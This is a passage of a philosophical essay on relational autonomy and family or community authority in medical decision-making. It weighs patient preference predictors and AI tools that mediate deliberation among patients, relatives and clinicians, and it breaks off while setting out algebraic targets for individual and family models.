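In *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves*, Christman (2004) objects that theories like Oshana's are perfectionist, meaning they build in a particular ideal of how people should live. If nobody can be autonomous while subordinate to someone else, only an egalitarian society can have autonomous members. A woman who prefers a traditional hierarchy is then by definition not autonomous, however much she has thought about it. Christman thinks a theory of autonomy should let her decide for herself how to live.

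The objection matters in a hospital because doctors normally have to respect a patient's autonomous decisions. If Ruth's decision to let her husband choose is not autonomous, the surgeon might feel free to override it for her own good, even though she is a competent adult who understands her options. Westlund adds that it seems disrespectful to contradict such a woman about what matters in her own life.

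One reply separates what autonomy is from what anyone may do to promote it. Ruth's marriage could reduce her autonomy without giving the surgeon or the state permission to interfere. The philosophers Stoljar and Daventry similarly argue that merely judging that someone lacks autonomy is not disrespectful. In *Defending Relational Autonomy*, Humphries (2025) defends accounts like Oshana's against the charges of perfectionism and paternalism, and against the complaint that they imply many people are much less autonomous than we usually suppose.

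The separation is logically sound, but it weakens autonomy in its main use in medical ethics, which is to protect a patient's decision from people who think they know better. If a doctor has to respect Ruth's choice whether or not it is autonomous, something other than autonomy is protecting it. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) makes the related argument that in an unjust society, theories that make good social conditions part of autonomy cannot limit paternalism as feminists need them to, and that they end up recommending actions that reinforce oppression.

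Uma Narayan's much less demanding standard may help here. She would treat a choice as autonomous if a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment makes it without outright coercion. A hospital could use that standard to decide whether to honour Ruth's choice, and a more demanding relational standard to decide what help to offer her. The surgeon would first make sure that Ruth had time alone to ask questions and knew she could change her mind, and would then accept that her husband may choose. This approach gives up the claim that one concept of autonomy can serve both purposes, which seems acceptable.

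### From the theory to the clinic

Vikki Entwistle and colleagues brought these ideas to general physicians in a 2010 article, *Supporting patient autonomy*. They argued that clinicians concentrate too much on the moment when a patient picks a treatment, and that the relationship between doctor and patient can itself strengthen or weaken the patient's autonomy. Carolyn McLeod gives the example of Anna, who miscarried at six weeks and could not put her distress into words, partly because other people implied that she had little to grieve about. Remarks such as "it could have been worse" gave her no reason to trust her own feelings. A doctor who made such a remark could damage her ability to make choices without interfering with the choices themselves.

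In *Fostering relational autonomy in end-of-life care*, Foo, Lin and colleagues (2024) complain that scholars have applied relational autonomy piecemeal, which leaves doctors with partial answers. Doctors need to know how to find out what a patient truly wants, how to engage the people close to her, and how to balance her interests against theirs. They also need to know whether they should ever try to change a patient's unconventional convictions to make her more autonomous. Foo and colleagues base their answer on Christman's procedural theory, with small modifications, and organise it into three dimensions: competence, authenticity and the involvement of significant others.

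Suppose that years later Ruth has advanced cancer and must decide whether to have more chemotherapy. She again says that her husband will choose. A clinician could work through the model as follows.

1. **Competence.** Foo and colleagues treat this as something more than decisional capacity, the standard check that a patient can make a given decision. Ruth may understand the chemotherapy perfectly well but have had little practice in asking what she wants. Christman's theory requires sustained critical reflection, so her oncologist might give her several conversations instead of one.
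2. **Authenticity.** The oncologist tries to find out whether the wish to defer is truly hers. Christman sees a person as someone whom her history and society have formed over time, so a single answer on a ward is thin evidence. How she and her husband have made other decisions, and how she feels about that when she looks back, would reveal more.
3. **Involvement of significant others.** The oncologist works out how large a part her husband should play. Here Foo and colleagues draw on Christman's later work on unequal relationships and helpful interlocutors. Ruth's husband might help her to think by reminding her of what she said when her sister was dying. He might also answer every question for her. The oncologist knows far more than she does, so could do either as well.

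The dimensions affect one another. Too little involvement could leave Ruth without the person who best helps her to reflect, and too much could hide what she wants. Because the model is procedural, it allows her to leave the choice to her husband if she still wants to after reflection. That avoids Christman's objection but leaves the model open to Benson's, since a lifelong habit of deference might persist however much she reflects.

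Much less of the model applies to S, because she has no competence for anyone to support and the people around her can only reconstruct what was authentic to her. A P4 is meant to help with that reconstruction, but it would do little to settle what part her husband and parents should play.

### Knowing the person

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, use relational ideas to argue that a P4 could not respect S's autonomy even if developers had solved every technical problem. They say respect still involves understanding and applying the personal reasoning behind her preferences. Citing Entwistle and colleagues, they add that this takes "rich relational and narrative experience of the person". A correct answer is not enough, because a surrogate could reach one by luck. If S's husband decided about the feeding by tossing a coin, and it landed on what she would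 have wanted, he would not have shown her much respect.

Starke and Jox also argue that the kind of agent making the decision matters. In their view, autonomy depends on consciousness, subjectivity and free will, and only another autonomous agent can fully respect it, in a relationship where each recognises the other as a person. Keeping the relatives in charge would not solve this. If a P4 were known to predict better than the relatives do, Starke and Jox doubt that anyone would be able, or allowed, to go against it, so the P4 would in practice make the decision. They also expect distressed relatives and doctors to be tempted to let it decide. Because nobody can check afterwards whether stopping S's feeding was right, somebody has to live with the responsibility, which software cannot do.

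In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues concede that a language model probably cannot understand a patient in the sense of consciously grasping her reasons. They think it only needs to supply information. It helps a family to know that their grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of recovering his full faculties, even if they cannot say why. They add that relatives often predict a patient's preferences badly despite having the rich experience Starke and Jox describe. A P4 could also give the family statements of reasons to assess, such as a relevant old email.

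This is a good answer to anyone who values intimate knowledge because it leads to better predictions. Starke and Jox also value it because they think that deciding from an understanding of S is part of respecting her. Better accuracy does not bear on that claim, and Earp and colleagues do not address the argument about recognition between persons. They could, however, compare the P4 with an advance directive. A directive is not an autonomous agent, but relatives who follow one can respect the person who wrote it. Similarly, S's husband could respect her while using a prediction, as long as he is really the one deciding.

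Much therefore depends on whether relatives would give way to the software. Starke and Jox predict this on the assumption that the software is clearly superior, but the predictor they later built with colleagues was at most 70.6 per cent accurate. Her parents could reasonably ignore a tool that is wrong about three times in ten, but they would find it much harder to ignore one that is 95 per cent accurate.

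The theologian and physician Jeffrey Bishop worries that a model built from past data leaves out what can transform a person, including spiritual insight and the love of her family. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on fixed memories of what she said and did. That is fair, but S's relatives can compare their memories and notice that she had been changing. Talking together may also remind them of things that none of them would have remembered alone.

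### A machine's answer at the bedside

Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, describe a patient whose children have to act on such memories. Ms. P has been on a ventilator for almost a week with respiratory failure and sepsis. She has brain damage from low blood pressure and lack of oxygen, and her kidneys are about to fail. Her children must soon decide whether she should have dialysis. They do not think it will benefit her, but an algorithm suggests that she would want it. Some of its evidence comes from three-year-old posts on Facebook, where she tended to look happier than she was. The posts do not reflect the decline in her quality of life that her children saw before she came into hospital.

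Earp and colleagues said that families could use the P4 voluntarily and alongside other evidence. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues anticipate this defence and doubt that it would work. American courts give substituted judgment priority over best interests, so a hospital might feel bound by the P4's prediction, which looks like the purest form of substituted judgment. A direct, numerical answer also appeals to people facing an agonising choice. Ms. P's children and doctors could then find it hard to consider whether dialysis would do her any good.

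Earp and colleagues discuss three related worries in their 2026 reply. Herington and Kluger fear that the P4 would undermine the collaboration and mutual understanding that shared decisions need. Rahimzadeh thinks relatives who disagree with the P4 might feel they must meet a higher burden of proof. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko would widen the conversation to include family, close friends and support workers. They argue that doctors may become more paternalistic if they rely on the output and leave out the people close to the patient.

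The reply is that, unless the patient is known to have wanted the P4, her family should have a say in whether and how to use it, and should receive counselling about how it works. Hospital policies should also make clear that people remain responsible for the decision. This largely answers Cordeiro and Kirjanenko, because nobody is proposing to replace the family with the software. It answers Herington and Kluger only if relatives agree about using the P4. S's husband might want a prediction while her parents refuse one, and offering it would then give them another thing to fight about.

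On the burden of proof, Earp and colleagues say that relatives already have to justify their views when they disagree with doctors, and that a family can decline to consider the prediction. The burden is therefore not new, but a prediction could make it heavier. A doctor who disagrees with Ms. P's daughter about dialysis has only an opinion about what her mother wanted, whereas the software's prediction looks like evidence. Being able to decline is of little use to the family once everyone in the room has heard the prediction.

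Earp and colleagues also see a benefit in disagreement. A relative who opposes the prediction would have to explain why, which might reveal that grief, money or the relative's own values were behind the objection. Rahimzadeh worries about the burden this places on relatives, but it also affects the patient. Having to explain would help S if her father objected because he could not bear to lose her, but it would harm her if her husband were right about her and bad at explaining why. Earp and colleagues accept that such conflicts could cause stress and call for tests. Their safeguards are a plausible but untested response to Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues, who worried that legal and psychological pressure would defeat this kind of safeguard.

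Earp and colleagues describe an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and must now make decisions for that parent. A P4 could strengthen the child by helping them take on this role. A relational theorist should welcome this, provided the child does not start deferring to the software instead.

### Software for joint deliberation

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, think these problems start with the design. They note that no hospital has adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since one was first proposed. They blame what they call the substitutive design fallacy, in which developers treat the predictor as an elaborate copy of an advance directive, which supplies a few general preferences regardless of the setting, the time available or the relationships among the people deciding. S's family might need one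 kind of help on the night of her cardiac arrest and another after six months of rehabilitation, but such a tool would give them the same output both times.

The second position is that software should help patients, relatives and clinicians deliberate together. In *Rethinking Health Agents*, Chung, Xu and Pollack (2026) sketch one such system using a fictional patient, Alex, who is 16 and has chronic kidney disease. A kidney specialist and a dietitian checked the case for realism. Alex and his parent agree to a strict low-salt diet without raising concerns. But the cafeteria food is salty, and he feels left out when he refuses his friends' snacks. His parent asks a general chatbot for meal plans, but its suggestions do not suit the family's budget, food or timetable. By the next appointment Alex has often broken the diet, and he and his parent are arguing about it. The clinician wants to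 protect his kidneys, his parent wants him to be safe, and he wants to be normal, but none of them has said so.

Chung and colleagues think separate chatbots make this worse, because each person gets advice that the others cannot see. Some earlier systems connected the parties, but mostly by passing information between them. The collaborator that Chung and colleagues propose would work on what the group understands. They divide this understanding into three levels, borrowed from a framework for teamwork in aviation and similar fields: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. Before an appointment, the software would help Alex log meals and say when the diet was hardest to keep. It would then summarise his salt intake and difficulties for everyone. During the appointment, it could show how his blood pressure might change if he followed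 the diet strictly or only most of the time. The clinician would keep authority over the decision, and Alex would still have a say in his care.

Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, suggest limits for such systems, drawing on their research into advance care planning and peer support. They want it to be obvious whether the software is advising, summarising or speaking for someone. It should have a narrow remit, and anyone should be able to trace who was responsible for a decision. It should also support the emotional work of caring for someone without replacing it. In planning for future incapacity, they favour stable systems that do not reinterpret what a person has said. This conflicts with Earp and colleagues' proposal that the P4 should discount a refusal that came from a fear of needles in favour of the patient's deeper values. A patient who had watched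 software do that might well feel overruled.

Both papers are proposals for workshops, and neither shows that a mediator improves decisions. Chung and colleagues ask whether one would ease tensions between people or add to them. Their design depends on everyone seeing the same information, which could backfire in an unequal relationship. Alex might stop logging the crisps he eats after practice if his parent can read the log. Ruth might tell the software privately that she wants the operation, and then find that sentence in a summary her husband reads. The theories of autonomy would lead to different designs. A developer following Christman might add questions about how Ruth came to leave such decisions to her husband. A developer following Westlund could have the software ask for her reasons and challenge them. If Ruth cannot risk contradicting her husband, however, Oshana's account implies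 that neither kind of conversation would make her autonomous, and the most useful feature might be a private channel to the surgeon.

S cannot take part in any deliberation after her collapse, but software could still help her husband and parents set out what each remembers, find where they actually disagree, and look at her messages together, much as Marchegiani proposes. It would have helped more if S had used it with them beforehand, but healthy 26-year-olds rarely discuss feeding tubes with their families.

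## The case for the family or community as the deciding unit

If S could still speak, supporters of the first two positions would let her overrule her relatives. Supporters of the third deny that she would always be entitled to do so, because they think a family, or sometimes a wider community, has authority of its own. Two very different arguments for giving families a say have shaped the medical debate. Ruiping Fan, who defends Confucian familism, bases his on the nature of the family, while the American philosopher John Hardwig begins with how one person's treatment affects everyone close to them.

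### Fan's Confucian argument

In *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997), Fan argued that the Western and East Asian principles of autonomy share no "abstract content". Most bioethicists in the 1990s thought that principles such as respect for autonomy held everywhere, and that cultures only interpreted the same abstract content differently. On Fan's account, the Western principle demands self-determination and promotes independence. It assumes a subjective conception of the good, on which what is good for a person depends on what she values. The East Asian principle requires family-determination and upholds "harmonious dependence". It assumes an objective conception of the good, on which some things are good for a person whatever she thinks of them.

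Fan (2015), in *Family-Oriented Informed Consent*, a collection of essays by East Asian and American scholars, drew on the contributors' reasons to defend family consent in East Asian medicine. The core of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A family is a moral reality in its own right. Its members are born or marry into roles, such as parent or wife, that they did not invent.
2. What is good for a sick person depends on virtues and ideals that her family and culture share, so her own wishes do not settle it.
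3. Her relatives have a moral duty to protect her, and they cannot carry it out unless they take part in decisions about her treatment.
4. The patient and her family therefore hold authority over her treatment jointly.

Fan wants the patient to share in the family's authority as one of its members, not to be ruled by her relatives. But the patient has no individual right to include her relatives in the decision or to exclude them. Most of the contributors use "family" to mean the traditional family, which is a married couple, their biological children, and the parents of whichever spouse is ill. S's family would include her husband and her parents.

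Some of the volume's other arguments support step 4 less than they seem to. The physician Jeffrey Bishop says relatives know a patient's values because they have shared her life. Jue Wang adds that illness can leave a patient frightened and confused, and that her family can judge whether a choice fits the life she has led. These are good reasons to consult relatives, and a relational theorist would accept both, but they support trusting whoever knows the patient best. If S's old flatmate understood her better than her husband did, the same arguments would be reasons to trust the flatmate instead.

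The argument therefore depends mainly on steps 1 and 3. Step 3 is not enough alone, because a duty to protect someone does not usually bring authority over her. A surgeon has a duty to protect S but still could not operate on her against her will. Fan can answer that relatives are bound to each other for life, while a surgeon and patient are not, but this matters only if step 1 is true. Someone who sees a family as several people who love and look after each other could accept every duty Fan describes and still reject the joint authority.

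Kam-Por Yu, another contributor, worries that familism might require a man to let his father die if that would help him look after the rest of his family better. Fan replies that maximising a family's total interests has never been the aim of Confucian ethics. The family reaches a proper decision by following virtues such as humaneness, filial piety and harmony, and by using established practices such as the family meeting. There is no formula for deciding between the patient's interests and the family's when they conflict.

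That answers Yu, but it can leave a family with little guidance. Fan reports Ilhak Lee's account that adult children in South Korea often keep a dying parent on a ventilator for as long as possible. Some do so even though the parent refused aggressive treatment, because they fear being accused of abandoning or killing the parent. Lee thinks filial duty, properly understood, allows children to choose palliative care instead, so he and the children he describes draw opposite conclusions from the same virtue.

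### Hardwig's argument from relatives' interests

In *What About the Family?*, Hardwig (1990) objected that the prevailing ethic of patient autonomy ignored families' interests in treatment decisions. His first premise is that these decisions can change relatives' lives, sometimes drastically. A husband may lose his job, his savings and his own health during his spouse's long illness. The second premise is that equal interests deserve equal weight, whether they belong to the patient or to somebody else, and whether or not they are medical. A rule based only on what the patient wants is therefore unfair to everyone else it affects.

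Suppose tube feeding could keep S alive at home for another ten years, but her husband would have to give up work to nurse her. Hardwig would count the husband's loss of his career whether or not it would have mattered to S. Hardwig also thinks patients have a duty to protect their families from the effects of their illness, and he eventually concluded that some have a duty to die. *Family Matters*, a dissertation on the family's role when a patient is competent, treats his argument as one from justice, which it calls a more radical reason for involving families.

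The premises are hard to dispute, but they establish only that relatives' interests count, not that relatives should help make the decision. A tenant has a large interest in whether her landlord sells the house, but she doesn't get a vote. S's husband could have a strong claim not to be made her unpaid nurse, and society could honour that claim by paying for a nurse. Blustein (1993), in *The Family in Medical Decisionmaking*, concluded that neither fairness nor communitarian concerns justify extending a competent patient's authority to her family.

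Hardwig needs a further premise to show that having an interest in a decision gives someone authority over it, perhaps that the people with most at stake should share in making it. That is plausible when a couple choose where to live, but less so when one person's stake is her life and another's is his savings, and the second person would be helping to make a decision from which he stood to gain.

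How much a family has at stake also depends on who pays for care. Hardwig was writing about the United States, where families bear much of the cost of illness. Good public nursing care would remove part of his argument, though relatives would still grieve and spend years visiting.

### Which argument survives if the other fails

If step 1 of Fan's argument is false and a family is just a collection of individuals, the joint authority in step 4 has no basis. Hardwig's argument would be unaffected, because he counts each person's interests separately. His argument would also cover people whom the traditional definition of a family leaves out. An unmarried partner who was going to nurse S would have a strong claim, and a father who had not spoken to her for years would have a weak one.

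If relatives' own interests should instead carry no weight in choosing S's treatment, Hardwig's argument would fail. Fan's would still hold, because it rests on the duty to protect S. On Fan's view, her family would share the decision even if a trust fund paid for all her care and nobody's life changed.

So each argument could succeed even if the other failed. Fan's would establish more if it worked, but it depends on a contested view of the family. Hardwig's rests on much weaker assumptions, but without the extra premise it shows only that relatives' interests should be considered, not that relatives should decide. The two arguments can also lead to opposite conclusions. If S's husband were worn out after six months, Hardwig would count his exhaustion as a reason to stop, while a Confucian might tell him that a good husband carries on.

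Families' authority probably has several sources. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, notes that reasonable people disagree about how much each source matters, so the scope of that authority will often remain controversial.

### The delegation reply

Many individualists think all this theory is unnecessary, because a patient who wants her family to decide can tell them to, and doctors who follow the family's decision will be respecting her autonomy. Beauchamp and Childress say in their textbook that a patient can autonomously choose to delegate, including by relying on a tradition or community that she regards as a legitimate source of direction.

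Tan and Neo (2026), in *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect*, use this point to defend the textbook against Fan and other Confucian critics. As Chinese Singaporeans, they know these traditions at first hand, and they do not think the principle of respect for autonomy assumes an isolated patient. They also rely on specification, Beauchamp and Childress' term for turning an abstract principle into definite rules about who should do what. A hospital in Hong Kong might specify the principle so that elderly patients and their adult children decide together. Fan had denied that such local rules share an underlying principle.

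Under Tan and Neo's fairly strict condition, a patient delegates only if she expressly says she wants to stay out of the decision and leave it to one or more relatives. They cite a researcher in Singapore who found that patients did not seem to lose their autonomy in family-centred decisions if staff formally asked each patient how she wanted to decide, she chose the family-centred process, and she could still raise questions freely.

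Suppose Mei, a 45-year-old teacher with early breast cancer, tells her doctor to settle everything with her mother and brother. Tan and Neo would let the family decide, and so would Fan, so ordinary cases like this can't show which of them is right. The fact that families in East Asia often make medical decisions is therefore no evidence that they have authority of their own, which is a strong point for the individualist.

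The familist objects to the question that the doctor had to ask. Ryan Nash, an American contributor to the 2015 volume, says that asking the individual whether she prefers family consent "already does violence to any family-oriented consent". The question assumes that the decision belongs to Mei and that she may delegate it to her family if she likes. Her mother's authority then comes from Mei and ends when Mei changes her mind. In Fan's view, her mother had a place in the decision before anyone asked Mei.

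If hospitals presume that patients decide alone, a family that has always made decisions together must fill in a form to keep doing so. That could feel cold, but the burden is small compared with the protection the presumption gives a patient who dreads her family's involvement and would never say so in front of them. If Mei does trust her mother, they lose little when a doctor checks.

More seriously, the delegation reply covers only people who have delegated. S never told anyone that her family should decide, so under Tan and Neo's strict condition her husband and parents have no delegated authority. An individualist has to base the family's role on something else, such as the law or a guess about what S would have said.

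A hidden diagnosis raises a similar problem. Wenqing Zhao discusses a Chinese woman who concealed her husband's cancer from him because she feared that the news would destroy his will to fight it. According to Fan, people in mainland China largely admired her. Her husband could not have delegated a decision he did not know existed, unless he had said earlier that he never wanted to hear bad news. Tan and Neo point out that in such cases respect for autonomy can give way to other moral concerns, such as sparing a patient distress. That may justify some delay in telling him, but the justification no longer rests on delegation. Tan and Neo also say that doctors should generally avoid excluding patients without their knowledge or permission.

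Specification does not close the gap either. If adult children share a decision because their parent asked them to, delegation already explains their role. But if Confucian culture gives them a part whether or not the parent asked, the hospital has adopted Fan's principle under another name. Tan and Neo seem to want the children's role to rest on delegation, since they call delegation the essential question and say no relative should overrule the patient.

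### When the patient wants to decide alone

The two views differ when Mei refuses to delegate. Suppose she tells her doctor that she will choose her own treatment and that he must not discuss it with her mother or brother, although her family has always made such decisions together. An individualist would have him keep the matter confidential. Fan thinks she has no right to exclude her family, which presumably means the doctor should involve them unless he has reason to think they would harm her.

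Once the family is involved in the decision, the two views may not differ much on whether Mei can be treated against her will. Fan says that, except in an emergency, doctors must persuade a patient to accept treatment and may not force her. If Mei refuses an operation that her brother favours, he can argue with her but cannot have it done without her agreement.

When patient and family cannot agree, Fan usually holds that the doctor should back whichever side better serves the patient's medical interest. Mei would therefore get an operation she wanted and her brother opposed, provided the doctor thought it sound. This protects patients from foolish relatives, but it also weakens the claim that the family is the deciding unit, because the doctor decides when patient and family disagree, which is when authority matters.

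The conflict is clearer in medical research. Suppose Mei recovers and wants to join a risky drug trial that will not benefit her. She understands the risks and wants to help future patients, but her family says no. Fan endorses Rui Deng's proposal for mainland China, which requires both the person and the family to agree to any significant experiment. Under this proposal, the family's refusal would keep Mei out of the trial, but the family could not make her take part if she declined. An individualist would let her join and regard the veto as interference.

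Deng's veto would make people safer, since anyone in the family can notice a danger that Mei has missed. It would also stop her from doing something generous with her own body because her relatives are more cautious than she is. Our judgment of the case depends almost entirely on whether we treat her mother's "no" as advice or as a decision. The delegation reply doesn't apply here because Mei hasn't delegated anything.

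S's situation is different again, because nobody can persuade her of anything. Fan acknowledges that East Asian families sometimes override an incompetent patient's earlier wishes when they think her best interests require it, which he calls a kind of family paternalism. Lawrence Yung defends it by arguing that the patient could have been persuaded to agree if she were competent and knew about her new condition. This is an odd defence for a familist, because it makes the decision depend on what the patient herself would have accepted. It is also too easy to use, since a family could claim that the author of almost any directive would eventually have been persuaded.

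Families can abuse this power. Fan has heard of Chinese families who kept relatives in a vegetative state on ventilators for years because the families enjoyed official privileges for as long as the patient lived. He replies that individual consent has similar problems, since a patient may demand that doctors keep him alive no matter what. But that patient is making the demand for himself. Fan's better safeguard is fallback rights, which apply when virtue or personal relationships break down. If a doctor finds evidence that a family does not care about the patient's interests, the doctor must step in and tell the patient the truth. Much then depends on whether doctors notice such evidence. In Taiwan, according to *Asian Bioethics in the 21st Century*, family paternalism was the biggest obstacle to patients' self-determination when the decision involved dying.

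### From families to communities

Arguments for family authority do not automatically extend to a village, a congregation or a people. Fan's argument depends on the lifelong care that relatives owe each other. Bishop says that the family, rather than the wider political community, does most of the work of caring for someone who falls ill. Hardwig's argument can extend beyond the family, but only to people the decision affects. A whole town has a stake in whether its residents accept a vaccine during an epidemic, but very few residents have any stake in the decision about S's feeding tube.

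Some defenders of communal decisions draw on ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, beginning with a 2007 article, built a moral theory from it in which right actions honour or promote harmony between people. People are in harmony when they share a way of life, thinking of themselves as "we" and pursuing projects together, and care about one another's good for its own sake.

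Metz's ubuntu would give Mei a reason to talk to her family before her operation, whether or not she wants to. It gives the community much weaker grounds for overruling her. In his later work he bases human dignity on each individual's capacity for communal relationships, so moral standing still belongs to individuals. Forcing a decision on Mei would also fall short of sharing a life with her. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti went further in 1984, arguing that in traditional African thought the community takes precedence over the individual, who becomes a full person by taking up a place in it. Kwame Gyekye, from Ghana, objected that people can still step back from their community's values and criticise them. Menkiti's view supports community authority much more easily than Metz's or Gyekye's does.

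Indigenous peoples often defend collective decisions on political grounds instead. They governed themselves before colonial states took many decisions away from them. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, recognises their right to take part in decisions that affect their rights through representatives they choose by their own procedures. This argument is strong for matters that concern a people as a whole, such as how to run its clinics, but it does not by itself show that a council may choose one member's cancer treatment.

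### Whether a community can want something

Software can estimate what a community wants only if the community is capable of wanting something. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. The group's attitudes must come from its members' attitudes, but they may differ from the majority view on a particular question.

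For example, the three members of a health council must decide whether to invite a mobile vaccination team next week. They agree that they should invite the team only if the vaccine is safe and the visit will not disrupt the harvest.

| | Is the vaccine safe? | Will the harvest be unaffected? | Invite the team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joseph | Yes | No | No |
| Grace | No | Yes | No |
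| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each member's view is consistent. By two votes to one, the council thinks that the vaccine is safe, that the harvest will be fine, and that it should not invite the team. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure meeting a few modest conditions can always prevent such results. To hold a view of its own, the council needs some way to notice the contradiction and resolve it, perhaps by voting on the two reasons and accepting the conclusion that follows from them.

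List later distinguished several kinds of collective attitude. An aggregate attitude summarises what individuals think, as an opinion poll does. People hold a common attitude when they all share it and know that they do. A corporate attitude belongs to a group organised well enough to be an agent. A PPP's survey gives only an aggregate attitude, while the third position needs a group that can reach a decision. S's family has no common attitude on the feeding question, and it will have no corporate attitude until its members find a way to decide.

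### Who speaks, and what happens to dissenters

Communities have different ways of deciding who represents them. In the Haudenosaunee Confederacy of north-eastern North America, clan mothers choose the chiefs and can remove one who fails in his duties, and the chiefs try to reach consensus in council. A developer who consulted only the chiefs would leave out the clan mothers who chose them.

Since 1989, New Zealand law has provided for family group conferences when officials have serious concerns about a child's safety. The conferences draw on Māori practice and include the wider family. Officials explain their concerns, then leave the relatives to talk in private. If the family and the officials agree on a plan, it normally goes ahead; if not, the matter can go to court. This is a workable way for relatives to decide as a group, with an outside check, although it deals with children and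 not with competent adults such as Mei.

Neither arrangement settles how much a dissenter should have to accept. We can use List and Pettit's conditions to establish that a council has a view, but a member may reasonably ask why that view should bind her. The usual answer is that she is free to leave, but that freedom is of little use to a sick woman who depends on her neighbours.

Agreement can also be misleading. Fan describes a Confucian expectation that each family will reach one decision on any important matter, and says that others will look down on a family that cannot. Most families therefore agree. But a daughter who thinks her father has had enough treatment may say nothing because she does not want to shame everyone, and the family's unanimous decision would hide her view.

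### Two studies of AI in families and communities

For *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) held eight day-long workshops with 108 Latin American participants in Peru, Argentina and Britain. Participants made up stories about health conversations and then tried a chatbot playing a character from their story. One theme the researchers identified was that the patient and family act as a single unit. A participant in Lima said that clinics often turn away older people who come alone, and that staff ask them whether they have any children.

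A smaller theme was the community as a decision-making unit, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers quote one participant in Lima, who said that in some places people receive and process information "as a community". This remark does not show that anyone accepts a community's authority over their treatment, since neighbours may discuss a vaccine together and then each decide for themselves.

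Other participants gave reasons to be wary of letting the family decide. In Huancayo, in the Andes, they said that husbands or in-laws often do not let women go to the doctor, especially if men will examine them. Some older relatives also see no need for a woman to give birth in a health centre. A chatbot that treated the household as its client might accept a mother-in-law's refusal on the woman's behalf. Professionals at the workshops said that patients hide things out of embarrassment or to keep them from relatives, and one thought patients would be more honest with a computer. Peters and colleagues want health chatbots to reflect relational ideas of family and community, but these remarks suggest that a chatbot would also have to keep some conversations private from the family.

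Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guides Whom?*, interviewed 38 adults from Bangladeshi Muslim families about religion, care and technology. They found that no single head of the family decided everything. Older relatives usually guided others on religion and family life, while younger ones took charge of online risks, a pattern the researchers call domain-dependent authority. For example, when a caller offered one man a refund on his pilgrimage and asked for his bank details, he rang his daughter, who recognised the scam.

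Family members could dispute authority even within a domain. One man thought his mother should not travel to religious study gatherings without a male relative, and showed her a video of a scholar who agreed with him. She said the scholar was wrong and still wanted to go.

The most useful evidence for designers is a pair of interviews with a mother and her daughter. The mother remembered that she and her husband settled things through discussion and that their girls could go anywhere as long as they said where. The daughter remembered that her parents never let her go anywhere and stopped her playing sports because the sun would darken her skin and spoil her chances of marriage. Software that relied on the mother's account would infer that the family made decisions by agreement.

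The study did not ask about medical treatment. Nearly half the participants were between 18 and 24, and about three-quarters lived in nuclear families, so it offers little evidence of how a large household would handle a case like S's. Its main recommendation still applies. When someone brings a family problem to an AI system, Biswas and colleagues want the system to explain what it is unsure of and offer some alternative interpretations, then return the question to the people involved. They would also separate the roles of advising, helping, checking and deciding, so that a daughter who screens her father's messages for scams does not end up making his decisions for him.

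### What the system would aim at

The target of a system built on the third position depends on which argument its designers accept. Under Fan's argument, the target is the decision that S's family ought to reach, given her condition, her good and the duties her relatives owe her. Because that decision is not a preference, software could not find it by learning what families usually choose. For example, a model trained on Korean hospital records might learn to recommend more ventilation, which Lee thinks is often a mistake. A P4's estimate of S's wishes would be only one piece of evidence about that decision.

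A system based on Hardwig's argument would estimate what each option would do to each person, including S. It would need information on who would do the nursing, who would pay, and for how long. It would also need a common measure for weighing one person's losses against another's, which Hardwig's principle of equal weight does not provide. For a community, the system should probably look for a position the group has adopted through its own procedures rather than invent one by averaging its members' answers.

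A familist system might help relatives write a directive together before anyone falls ill. Yaning Yang, another contributor to Fan's volume, proposes that the patient and all her major family members sign it and jointly choose who will speak for her later. The discussion might prevent a dispute like the one over S. But one stubborn relative could block the document. Hon Chung Wong, who also contributed to the volume, does not consider it anti-family for a patient to write her own.

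S's family wrote nothing, and her husband and parents disagree. Fan's approach suggests a family meeting rather than a vote, which her parents would win two to one only because both are still alive. Fan draws on Shui Chuen Lee's account of Taiwan, where medical staff can lead such meetings, correct misunderstandings about the prognosis and learn how the family works. The software could prepare for the meeting by collecting what each relative remembers of S and setting out the medical facts. On Hardwig's view, it should also show who would bear the burden of each option. If her parents saw that they were asking her husband to do ten years of nursing, they might offer to share it.

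If the meeting failed, the system should report that the family has not decided, and someone outside the family would have to act. Fan would rely on the doctor, and Taiwan's experience is some reason not to use a committee instead. An earlier version of Taiwan's hospice law required an ethics committee to approve a family's decision to withhold resuscitation. According to Lee, committees refused reasonable requests because their members feared accusations from other relatives, and a 2012 revision removed the requirement.

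The doctor can protect S only if he learns that something is wrong. If the system accepted only the family's joint statement, he would never learn from it that S's father had privately admitted she would have hated this, or that one relative was frightened of another. So even designers who think the decision belongs to the family would need to let each member speak to the system alone.

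## When individual and family models give different answers

After each relative has spoken to the system alone, the system must then turn what they said into advice. Simple algebra shows where a model of the patient and a model of her family give different answers, and how hard it can be to tell the two models apart.

In an invented example, a mother with advanced heart failure can have treatment at home or move into a hospice, and she can still decide for herself. If she chooses home, her daughter would have to give up her job to care for her. Each woman scores both options from 0 to 10 by how well they would turn out for her, ignoring the effect on the other.

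| | Home treatment | Hospice |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 6 | 4 |
| Daughter | 1 | 7 |

### Three targets

Write M for the mother's score for an option and D for the daughter's. A system could aim at any of these targets:

| Target | Formula | Home treatment | Hospice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother's self-regarding score | M | 6 | 4 |
| The mother's full score | M + *a* × D | 6 + *a* | 4 + 7*a* |
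| A family score | M + *w* × D | 6 + *w* | 4 + 7*w* |

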